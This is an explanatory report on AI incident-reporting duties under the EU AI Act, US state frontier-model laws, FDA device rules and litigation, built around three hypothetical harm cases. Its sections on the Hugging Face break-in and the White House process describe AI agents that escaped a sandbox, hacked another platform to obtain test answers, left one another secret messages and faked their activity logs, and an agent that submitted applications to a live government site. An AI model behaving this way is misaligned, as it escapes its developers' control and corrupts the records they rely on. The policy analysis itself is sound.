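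This is a realistic plan for getting some data, but reporting of Cases A, B and C would have to wait because none of them is a security incident. The internal records would help a developer fix its own chatbot, but its competitors and the public would learn nothing from them. The recommendation for companies also assumes that the company knows about the harm, which the developer in Case C does not.

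McGregor hopes for the blameless culture that makes aviation reporting work. The AIID can't provide that itself, because its entries name the developer and the deployer whenever the sources do. NASA, by contrast, publishes pilots' reports without names. A recruitment firm that reported its own biased screening tool to the AIID would publicly name itself as the deployer.

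## What the EU AI Act does with a disclaimed use

The incident databases depend on volunteers and journalists, whereas the EU's AI Act requires certain companies to report serious harm to a regulator. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed some of these stages. Whether anyone must report a harm depends on who built the system, who used it, whether the law classes it as high-risk, and whether the relevant articles apply yet. A developer's disclaimer can affect several of these factors.

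### Providers, deployers and private users

Most duties under the Act fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a "personal non-professional activity", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Another article of the Act confirms that private individuals have none of a deployer's obligations, so the adult in Case A, who asked a chatbot about their own symptoms, has no duty to report. A doctor who asks the same chatbot about a patient is a deployer, and so is a recruiter who pastes CVs into it.

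The Act's main reporting duty covers only high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III lists these uses, which include certain tasks in education, employment and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software as an example. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an independent assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. Many medical devices belong to this group.

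### What the provider intends

Whether a general-purpose system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Article 3 defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

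The provider writes all of the documents that define a system's intended purpose, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would make it harder to avoid the high-risk rules by adding one sentence to the terms of service. Under the draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses become part of its intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service is also not enough if the provider's examples, marketing or product positioning promote that use. Limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials.

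Suppose a developer's terms forbid customers from using its chatbot to assess job applicants, but its website shows a recruiter ranking CVs with it. Under the draft guidelines, the chatbot is high-risk and the developer is its provider. If the developer instead rules out use in hiring on its website, in its instructions and through its sales staff, the exclusion probably holds.

Many policies ban some uses only conditionally. Anthropic's and OpenAI's, for example, allow AI in hiring if a person reviews the output. But software that ranks CVs is normally high-risk with or without a reviewer. A developer with a conditional ban has therefore not excluded high-risk use, and on a strict reading of the draft its whole chatbot would be high-risk.

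The European Commission says that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy (2026) and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). It had apparently not done so by early December.

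### When a deployer becomes the provider

A business can also take over the provider's duties from the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an official copy of the amended text, this happens in three situations:

- The business puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

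The third situation is the usual one for disclaimed uses. If an employer turns a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants, and the chatbot's developer has clearly excluded hiring, the employer replaces the developer as the tool's provider. The employer's intended purpose then applies, so the employer cannot argue that hiring was a misuse.

It is less clear how much a business must do before it has changed a system's purpose. A recruiter who pastes a few CVs into a consumer chatbot breaks the developer's terms, but it would be surprising if the recruiter then had to produce the technical documentation and carry out the checks the Act requires of providers. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle this.

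Normally the original developer must cooperate closely with the new provider. Since July 2026 the article has specified that this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describing the system's known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the developer has made clear that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

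Suppose the employer's new tool starts rejecting applicants from one ethnic group. The employer has to find out why, but the disclaimer allows the developer to withhold the fact that the model is known to penalise certain names. A developer with a blanket ban has fewer duties than one that permits use in hiring under conditions, although the second has probably thought harder about how to make that use safe.

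The exemption is also awkwardly drafted. It provides that "this paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph contains the rule that the original developer stops being the provider. Under a literal reading, a developer that excluded high-risk uses would therefore remain a provider. Legislators probably did not intend this, because the rest of the sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation.

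Another paragraph of Article 25 may help the new provider anyway. Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The paragraph has no exception for suppliers that disclaimed the use, though it exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council also added breaches of both paragraphs to the list of offences that can lead to fines. A developer could still argue that it never agreed to supply a forbidden use, and nobody has yet tested that argument in court.

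### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it happened. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
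- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A near miss is not a serious incident, because nothing on the list has happened.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also sets fixed deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

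| What happened | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that needs more time may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report.

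In September 2025 the Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which explains how serious a harm must be to require a report. Any condition that requires a hospital stay counts as serious harm to health, so the harm to the adult in Case A would qualify. Interference with fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and large-scale. One example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, but a single unfair rejection would probably not be enough.

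Article 26 also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft treats a provider that has not answered within 24 hours as unreachable.

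Suppose an employer bought a screening tool from a software company and discovers on Monday 3 January 2028 that the tool has been rejecting applicants by ethnicity. The employer must tell the software company by Tuesday. If the company replies, it must report by 19 January at the latest. If the company has not answered by Wednesday, the employer must file the report itself by 18 January. American hospitals and device manufacturers divide the work in a similar way, but the European deployer must also inform the regulator about every serious incident.

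The European Parliament and Council changed who receives some reports. If the same company built both the system and the model it runs on, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, it reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. The AI Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based.

Medical devices are largely outside Article 73. If a high-risk system is a device, or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Injuries are reported through the medical device system, which excludes abnormal use. So if a doctor knowingly uses an AI device on a patient whom its instructions exclude and the patient is harmed, the manufacturer may have no duty to report under either law. A similar exception applies to providers in other sectors, such as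 finance and energy, that already have equivalent reporting duties.

### Wrong, unexpected use

The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* also limits which uses count. An incident must be a cause of the harm, meaning the harm would probably not have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when a system wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses the illness. But the draft would count such causes only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the incident was not due to "wrong, unexpected use" or users' unexpected errors.

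This is weak grounds for excluding every use that a developer's terms forbid, because the draft explicitly includes foreseeable misuse, which is by definition outside the intended purpose. The developer would have to show that the misuse was unexpected, and a specific ban suggests that it expected someone to try. So many people ask chatbots about their health that no developer could plausibly call such questions unexpected.

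Some breaches are harder to classify. If a customer promises in a contract to have a person review every rejection and then secretly drops the review, the developer could argue that it had no reason to expect this. A critic could reply that people who use automated tools often stop checking them. The draft does not settle the point, and the provider is the first to assess its own case.

The AI draft's test is still wider than the one in the EU's device rules, which exclude abnormal use. It depends on whether the provider could have foreseen the use, so someone who knowingly ignores a disclaimer may cause a reportable incident, provided that people commonly ignore it.

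The EU took a stricter approach to foreseeable misuse in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even a provider that never intended this use breaks the law if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report to it, so prohibiting the use in its usage policy is unlikely to be enough. The ban does not require the provider to pass these reports on to a regulator.

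The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft on 26 September, almost two months late. The comment period closed in November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared. Several lists in the draft contain placeholders, including the one that explains when a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable.

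### The separate duty on the largest models

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, have a reporting duty that does not depend on whether any system is high-risk. Article 55 requires them to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The article does not mention intended purpose, so a disclaimer does not obviously exempt the developer.

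It is hard to decide what counts as a serious incident for a model, because the Act defines the term for AI systems and a model is only one part of a system. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* refers developers to Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that they can follow to show compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. US drug law has a similar clause.

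Events in 2026 showed how unclear the reporting threshold is. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI told the EU authorities. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a later security incident, the RubyGems incident, for which OpenAI filed no formal report. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

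*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The questions concern break-ins to computer systems by AI agents, which attracted worldwide attention. If developers and regulators disagree about whether even those events are reportable, a developer is unlikely to report one patient's hospital stay.

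GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also criticizes the EU for not requiring an independent investigation after a report. The developer investigates itself, whereas the independent NTSB investigates American air accidents.

### What applies today

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| **2 August 2025** | Reporting for models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
| **2 August 2026** | Article 73, on paper; enforcement of the rules already in force |
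| **2 December 2027** | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, including Articles 25 and 26 |
| **2 August 2028** | The same rules for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III but not Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. However, only providers of high-risk systems have to report under Article 73, and the postponed sections contain the rules that make a system high-risk. In practice, Article 73 therefore probably binds nobody until December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the high-risk rules and lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The first of the standards for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

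Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the European Parliament and Council, if one unit was sold or put into service before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

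A private recruitment firm could put a screening tool into service in November 2027 and never have to report under Article 73. It would probably lose this exemption eventually, since developers retire old models and customers have to move to new ones. But the Act does not specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in design, which would end the exemption.

### Who would report the three cases

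Today, Article 55 contains the only reporting duty in the Act that could cover any of the three cases. It applies only if the developer's model has systemic risk, the developer learns of the harm, and the harm is serious enough. The table shows who would report once the high-risk rules apply.

| | Who would have to report | What could prevent a report |
|---|---|---|
| **Case A**: chatbot falsely reassures a patient | The developer, but only if the chatbot itself counts as high-risk | The developer never hears about the hospital stay |
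| **Case B**: hiring tool rejects applicants by ethnicity | The recruitment firm | The firm never compares rejection rates, or the tool is old enough to be exempt |
| **Case C**: counselling app harms a user | The app company, under device law, if the app is a medical device | The app is not a device |

In Case A, the hospital has no duty under the Act because it did not use the chatbot. General health advice is not on the Annex III list, and the closest entry covers emergency patient triage. If the chatbot were a medical device, the injury would be handled under the device system. Otherwise, a reporting duty could arise only through an unrelated use, hiring. If the developer's policy allows CV screening with human review, the draft guidelines could make the whole chatbot high-risk. Article 73 covers "any serious incident" with a high-risk system, whether or not the high-risk use caused it,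 so the developer would have to report the hospital stay to the AI Office. A competitor that had clearly excluded all high-risk uses would have no such duty, even if its chatbot had given the same patient the same answer.

The Commission probably did not intend that result, and a final version of the guidelines could remove it. The adult can also complain to a regulator under Article 85, but only about a suspected breach of the Act, and a false reassurance is not necessarily a breach.

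In Case B, the recruitment firm is the provider because it built a screening system on the developer's model and put it into service for its own use. It is also the deployer, so it has no one else to inform before reporting to the regulator. The developer's ban on unreviewed decisions does not change the firm's duty. If the firm had rejected applicants in several countries, the two-day limit for widespread infringements might apply.

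Here the law puts the duty on the company that has the records, which is an improvement on the incident databases, though the company may still fail to look at them. The Omnibus removed one excuse for not looking by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. But the new article does not extend the duty to check for bias to anyone new.

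A firm that does find the pattern has reason not to report it. Article 73 contains no safe harbour and no clause stating that a report is not an admission. The market surveillance authority must also pass reports about fundamental rights to the national bodies that enforce those rights, including through laws against discrimination, and these are the bodies most likely to act against the firm.

The developer might have to help with the investigation. Its policy permits hiring tools with human review, so it has not clearly specified that its system must never become high-risk.

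**Case C.** Counselling is not on the Annex III list either. An app that infers emotions from a user's voice or face could count as emotion recognition, which is on the list. An app that only reads text would not, because the Act's definition requires biometric data. If the app is a medical device that needs independent assessment, it will be high-risk from August 2028, but reports of a user's injury will still go through the medical device system. If the app falls into neither category, nobody has to report under Article 73, even if the user dies.

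If the open-weight model has systemic risk, its developer could have a duty under Article 55, but the developer cannot see how people use the model. If the app is high-risk, the requirement for a written agreement would also apply to the developer, because open-source general-purpose models are not exempt. The developer probably could not reach such an agreement with everyone who downloads the model.

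### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive may affect what companies are willing to write in harm reports, though it does not require them to report. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, but not that the company was careless.

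Courts will have to consider the reasonably foreseeable use of a product when deciding whether it is defective. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. A patient like the one in Case A could therefore sue despite the chatbot's terms, though proving that the answer made the illness worse would be difficult. The directive does not provide compensation for discrimination, so the applicants in Case B would have to rely on other laws.

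Courts will also be able to order companies to disclose relevant evidence, which could include internal records of an incident. McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, mainly blames this kind of risk for companies' silence. The AI Act does little to offset it. The Commission's template for the largest models includes a statement that a report is not an admission, but Article 73 does not.

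## What the United States and other countries require

The United States has no general counterpart to the EU rule that providers of high-risk AI must report serious incidents. Three states require developers of the most powerful models to report certain events, and federal device law covers AI products that count as medical devices. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no federal law clearly requires a company to report an incident even when its AI agents have escaped a test and broken into someone else's computers.

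### Three state laws with one definition

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
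| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **Who reports** | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| **To whom** | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general and the state emergency agency |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
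| **Imminent risk of death or serious injury** | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |

A frontier developer is one that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only the largest training runs exceed. The duty to report applies to all frontier developers, but those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Businesses that only use these models have no duty to report.

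If a developer learns of a reportable incident at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, it must report the incident to New York and Illinois by noon on Thursday and to California by 16 March.

The laws require reports only of a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives four kinds, and New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) repeats them almost word for word:

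- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

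A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

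Earlier versions of the California and New York laws went further. A legislative analysis of SB 53 records that late amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a kind of incident, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A breach of a developer's terms might have qualified, but only if it also provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York has since replaced that text with California's definition.

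California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their disclaimers. When they release a model, they must state its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and give people a way to contact the company. The law does not require them to publish harms that follow when people ignore the disclaimers.

### Why ordinary harm falls below the threshold

In Case A, a chatbot falsely reassures an adult who ends up in hospital. The adult was injured, but nobody stole the model's weights, and it is hard to argue that anyone lost control of a model that answered the question it was asked. Many such cases could not add up to a catastrophe either. If the same fault put 200 users in hospital, the developer could argue that these were 200 separate incidents. Even if the state treated one faulty update as a single incident, the model would still not have helped with a weapon, evaded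 control or committed anything like a crime.

Case B, the biased hiring tool, fails at an earlier stage. The recruitment firm did not train the model, so it isn't a frontier developer. The definition also covers death, injury and property damage but not discrimination.

In Case C, the company running the counselling app is not a frontier developer either. The developer of the open-weight model might be one, if its training run was large enough, but it can't see what happens in the app. If it did learn of a user's death, whether the death was a critical safety incident would depend on whether anyone had lost control of the model, and SB 53 does not define loss of control. A bereaved family could argue that a model which encourages self-harm against its developer's instructions is out of control. This reading is strained because it would make almost any bad answer that led to an injury a critical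 safety incident.

Members of the public may report too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they can file confidentially, and New York must set up a similar channel. But both laws limit these reports to critical safety incidents, and California's form requires people to explain why the incident qualifies as one. The patient in Case A could fill in the form but would have no valid reason to give. Cal OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

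The reports are also exempt from public records laws. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York's office must send the governor and legislative leaders anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed each year from 2028, so they will at least see whether developers report anything.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of the threshold came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access, and inferred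 that Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had linked it to the test.

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 10 August, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. The news site Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a senior Cal OES official, testified at the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later added that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

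Most of the definition supports Snow. The models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the damage was far below $1 billion. They also escaped their developer's control, but nobody died or was injured.

It is less clear whether the provision on deception applies. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. METR published this in late August, after Snow had testified. California could therefore argue that the models deceived their developer in a way the exclusion does not cover. The remaining question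 would be whether this demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The office does not appear to have taken the view that the exclusion leaves this deception uncovered.

Neither the break-in nor Case A meets the threshold for reporting. If an event involves no deception, stolen weights or catastrophe, a developer must report it only if it combines a loss of control with an injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI lost control of its models, and the patient's injury in Case A involved no loss of control. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

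### Proposals to lower the threshold

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

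Most of the proposals would extend reporting to more events like the break-in. GovAI recommends that developers also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, that they preserve specified data, and that governments try out safe harbours for early and candid reports. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The proposals would still count only near misses involving a potential catastrophe or a rogue model, so they would not cover a patient's delayed treatment.

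Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, come closer to addressing disclaimed uses. They criticise New York for defining risk by the computing power used in training, when an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting where people deploy it may matter more. Because developers of open-weight models cannot observe incidents, Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, which would include the app company in Case C. They also recommend making reports less burdensome to file, since the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. Their proposal would need common standards for what to report, which they acknowledge do not yet exist.

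In Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, as introduced in the General Assembly, would let the public and large chatbot providers report safety incidents involving chatbots to the attorney general. The bill is unrelated to the law signed in July.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

American hospitals and manufacturers have to report serious injuries only if a medical device may have contributed to them, so this duty covers a health chatbot only if it is a device. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a paper for its advisers, quotes the legal definition, which includes any machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention. Congress has excluded from this definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is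 unrelated to disease.

A developer whose marketing, instructions and terms all exclude diagnosis and treatment can argue that it does not intend its product for either. If the FDA accepts this, the developer is not a device manufacturer and has no reports to file. The hospital that treats the patient in Case A has no duty to report either, even if a doctor reads the conversation and is certain that the answer caused the delay. A disclaimer has less effect once a product is a device, because off-label use does not excuse anyone from reporting a serious injury.

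The FDA revised two guidance documents in January 2026. One concerns software that helps health professionals make decisions. Congress had already excluded some of this software from the definition of a device, provided that the professional can check the basis for a recommendation. The FDA now also does not intend to regulate some tools that offer a single recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate. The other document loosens the FDA's policy on low-risk wellness products. These changes reduce the number of products that the FDA oversees, and so the number of harms that anyone has to report. But the exclusion for decision software covers only advice to professionals, so the developer of a chatbot that advises patients has to rely on its claim that the chatbot is not intended for medical use.

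Similarly, the counselling app in Case C is probably a device if the company claims that it treats depression, but has a good chance of falling outside the definition if the company promises "emotional support" and avoids naming any illness. The FDA's advisory paper reported in November 2025 that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, none of them for mental health, and that most mental health apps were consumer wellness products it had not reviewed.

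### The argument that health chatbots are unregulated devices

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their health records and helps them understand test results and prepare for appointments. The announcement called it "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a Petrie-Flom Center article by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that this disclaimer does not settle whether ChatGPT Health is legally a medical device.

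Martin and Peile start from the FDA's power to infer what a manufacturer intends from any relevant source, including the product's design, the circumstances of its distribution and the company's knowledge of how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health, and some of them will predictably use the health version to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI could have built in restrictions to stop this and did not, Martin and Peile treat their absence as a deliberate design choice and conclude that the product's intended use includes diagnosis. Diagnosis is a device function, and one such function can bring a product under the FDA's authority even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.

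One objection is that a company can foresee a use without intending it. A company that sells medical textbooks or runs a search engine also knows that people use its product to diagnose themselves, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it a device manufacturer. Similarly, under US regulations, a device that the FDA has already authorised does not acquire a new intended use solely because its manufacturer knows that health professionals use it for that purpose. If knowledge of a use plus a lack of safeguards were enough to establish intent, the FDA would have to regulate most general-purpose chatbots, since nearly all of them answer medical questions.

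Martin and Peile can respond that a textbook doesn't read the user's own records and apply them to the user's symptoms. This difference makes their case stronger for ChatGPT Health than for an ordinary chatbot that somebody asks about chest pain. Their inference from missing safeguards is the weakest step, because a developer may leave a function open for many reasons. For example, refusing all questions about symptoms would stop people from getting useful information.

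If the FDA adopted that view, OpenAI and the hospital would have the usual duties to report a serious injury from a device. A hospital stay alone would not count as a serious injury. Both duties would still depend on someone learning that the patient had consulted a chatbot.

### Sharing the monitoring of generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking who should monitor generative AI after it goes on sale. The insurer Medmarc summarises it in *FDA Seeks Feedback on Oversight of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. FDA staff consider it impractical to test every input such a product might receive, particularly when its stated purpose is broad and its model keeps changing. The agency may therefore have to rely more on evidence from actual use, with closer monitoring where an error would do more harm or the software acts with more autonomy.

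The paper suggests that health care institutions, payers such as insurers, and standard-setting bodies might share the work of tracking performance with the developer. Hospitals have a clinical reason to look for errors, and an insurer could notice that patients who used one product returned to hospital more often. The FDA accepted comments on the paper until 19 October and has not turned its ideas into rules. The ideas also concern only devices, so they would give nobody a duty to monitor the chatbot in Case A while its developer's disclaimer keeps it from counting as one.

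### Counting referrals to crisis services

California has a separate law for companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to maintain a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and describe its procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. It must not identify users.

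The counselling app in Case C might well be a companion chatbot under SB 243. If so, the duty would apply whichever model the app ran on and whatever that model's licence excluded. SB 243 therefore avoids two problems in SB 53, because its duty falls on the company that runs the service and doesn't depend on the size of the model.

But operators have to report only referrals, not deaths or injuries. If an app recognises that 1,000 users are in danger and refers them all, its operator reports 1,000. If the app recognises only 600 of them, the operator reports 600, and the app appears to have fewer users at risk. Users whom the app fails to recognise are missing from the figures, even if they die. The figures could be useful alongside an estimate of how many users were in danger, but the law does not require one.

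### Lawsuits as an unplanned reporting channel

The public has often learned the details of the most serious harms from lawsuits. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months, took his own life. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* quoted the conversations at length and alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If that is right, OpenAI had a detailed record of the danger, and no law required it to report the flags or the death.

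In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product or from unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use. It cited its warning not to rely on the output and its terms, which barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, prohibited its use for self-harm and forbade users to bypass its safeguards. It also stated that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer objected that the company was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

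The developer's answer to the complaint sets out its defences, which are no more proven than the family's claims. But the filing is a clear example of a developer using disclaimers to contest responsibility. A drug manufacturer could make the same argument in court but would still have had to report the death.

Lawsuits produce better evidence than most reports, because a court can order a company to hand over its records and each side has a reason to find mistakes in the other's account. But they are a poor way to find out how often harm happens, because a family has to suspect the chatbot, find the conversation, and persuade a lawyer that the harm is serious enough to justify the cost. Few lawyers would take Case A, since the patient recovered and would have to prove that seeing a doctor earlier would have made a difference. In Case B, the applicants would first have to learn that the tool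 existed. The conversations in Case C could be on a small company's servers, and the company may not keep them if it goes out of business.

### The White House process

The US government began building a disclosure process in October 2026, after Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. The model was meant to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. None of the applications were processed.

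The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day three federal agencies, responsible for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

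Those practices define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent, without being instructed to, significantly breaches the limits its operator has set. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the agencies also want near misses reported. The threshold is therefore far lower than California's, and both the Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications appear to meet it. The practices also recommend preserving evidence, keeping tamper-proof logs and analysing root causes, much as aviation investigators do.

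None of this helps with disclaimed uses, because the channel federal officials are creating is for AI that does things nobody told it to do. In Case A, the user asked for an opinion and the model gave one. In Case B, the firm's own instructions produced the rejections.

### Other countries

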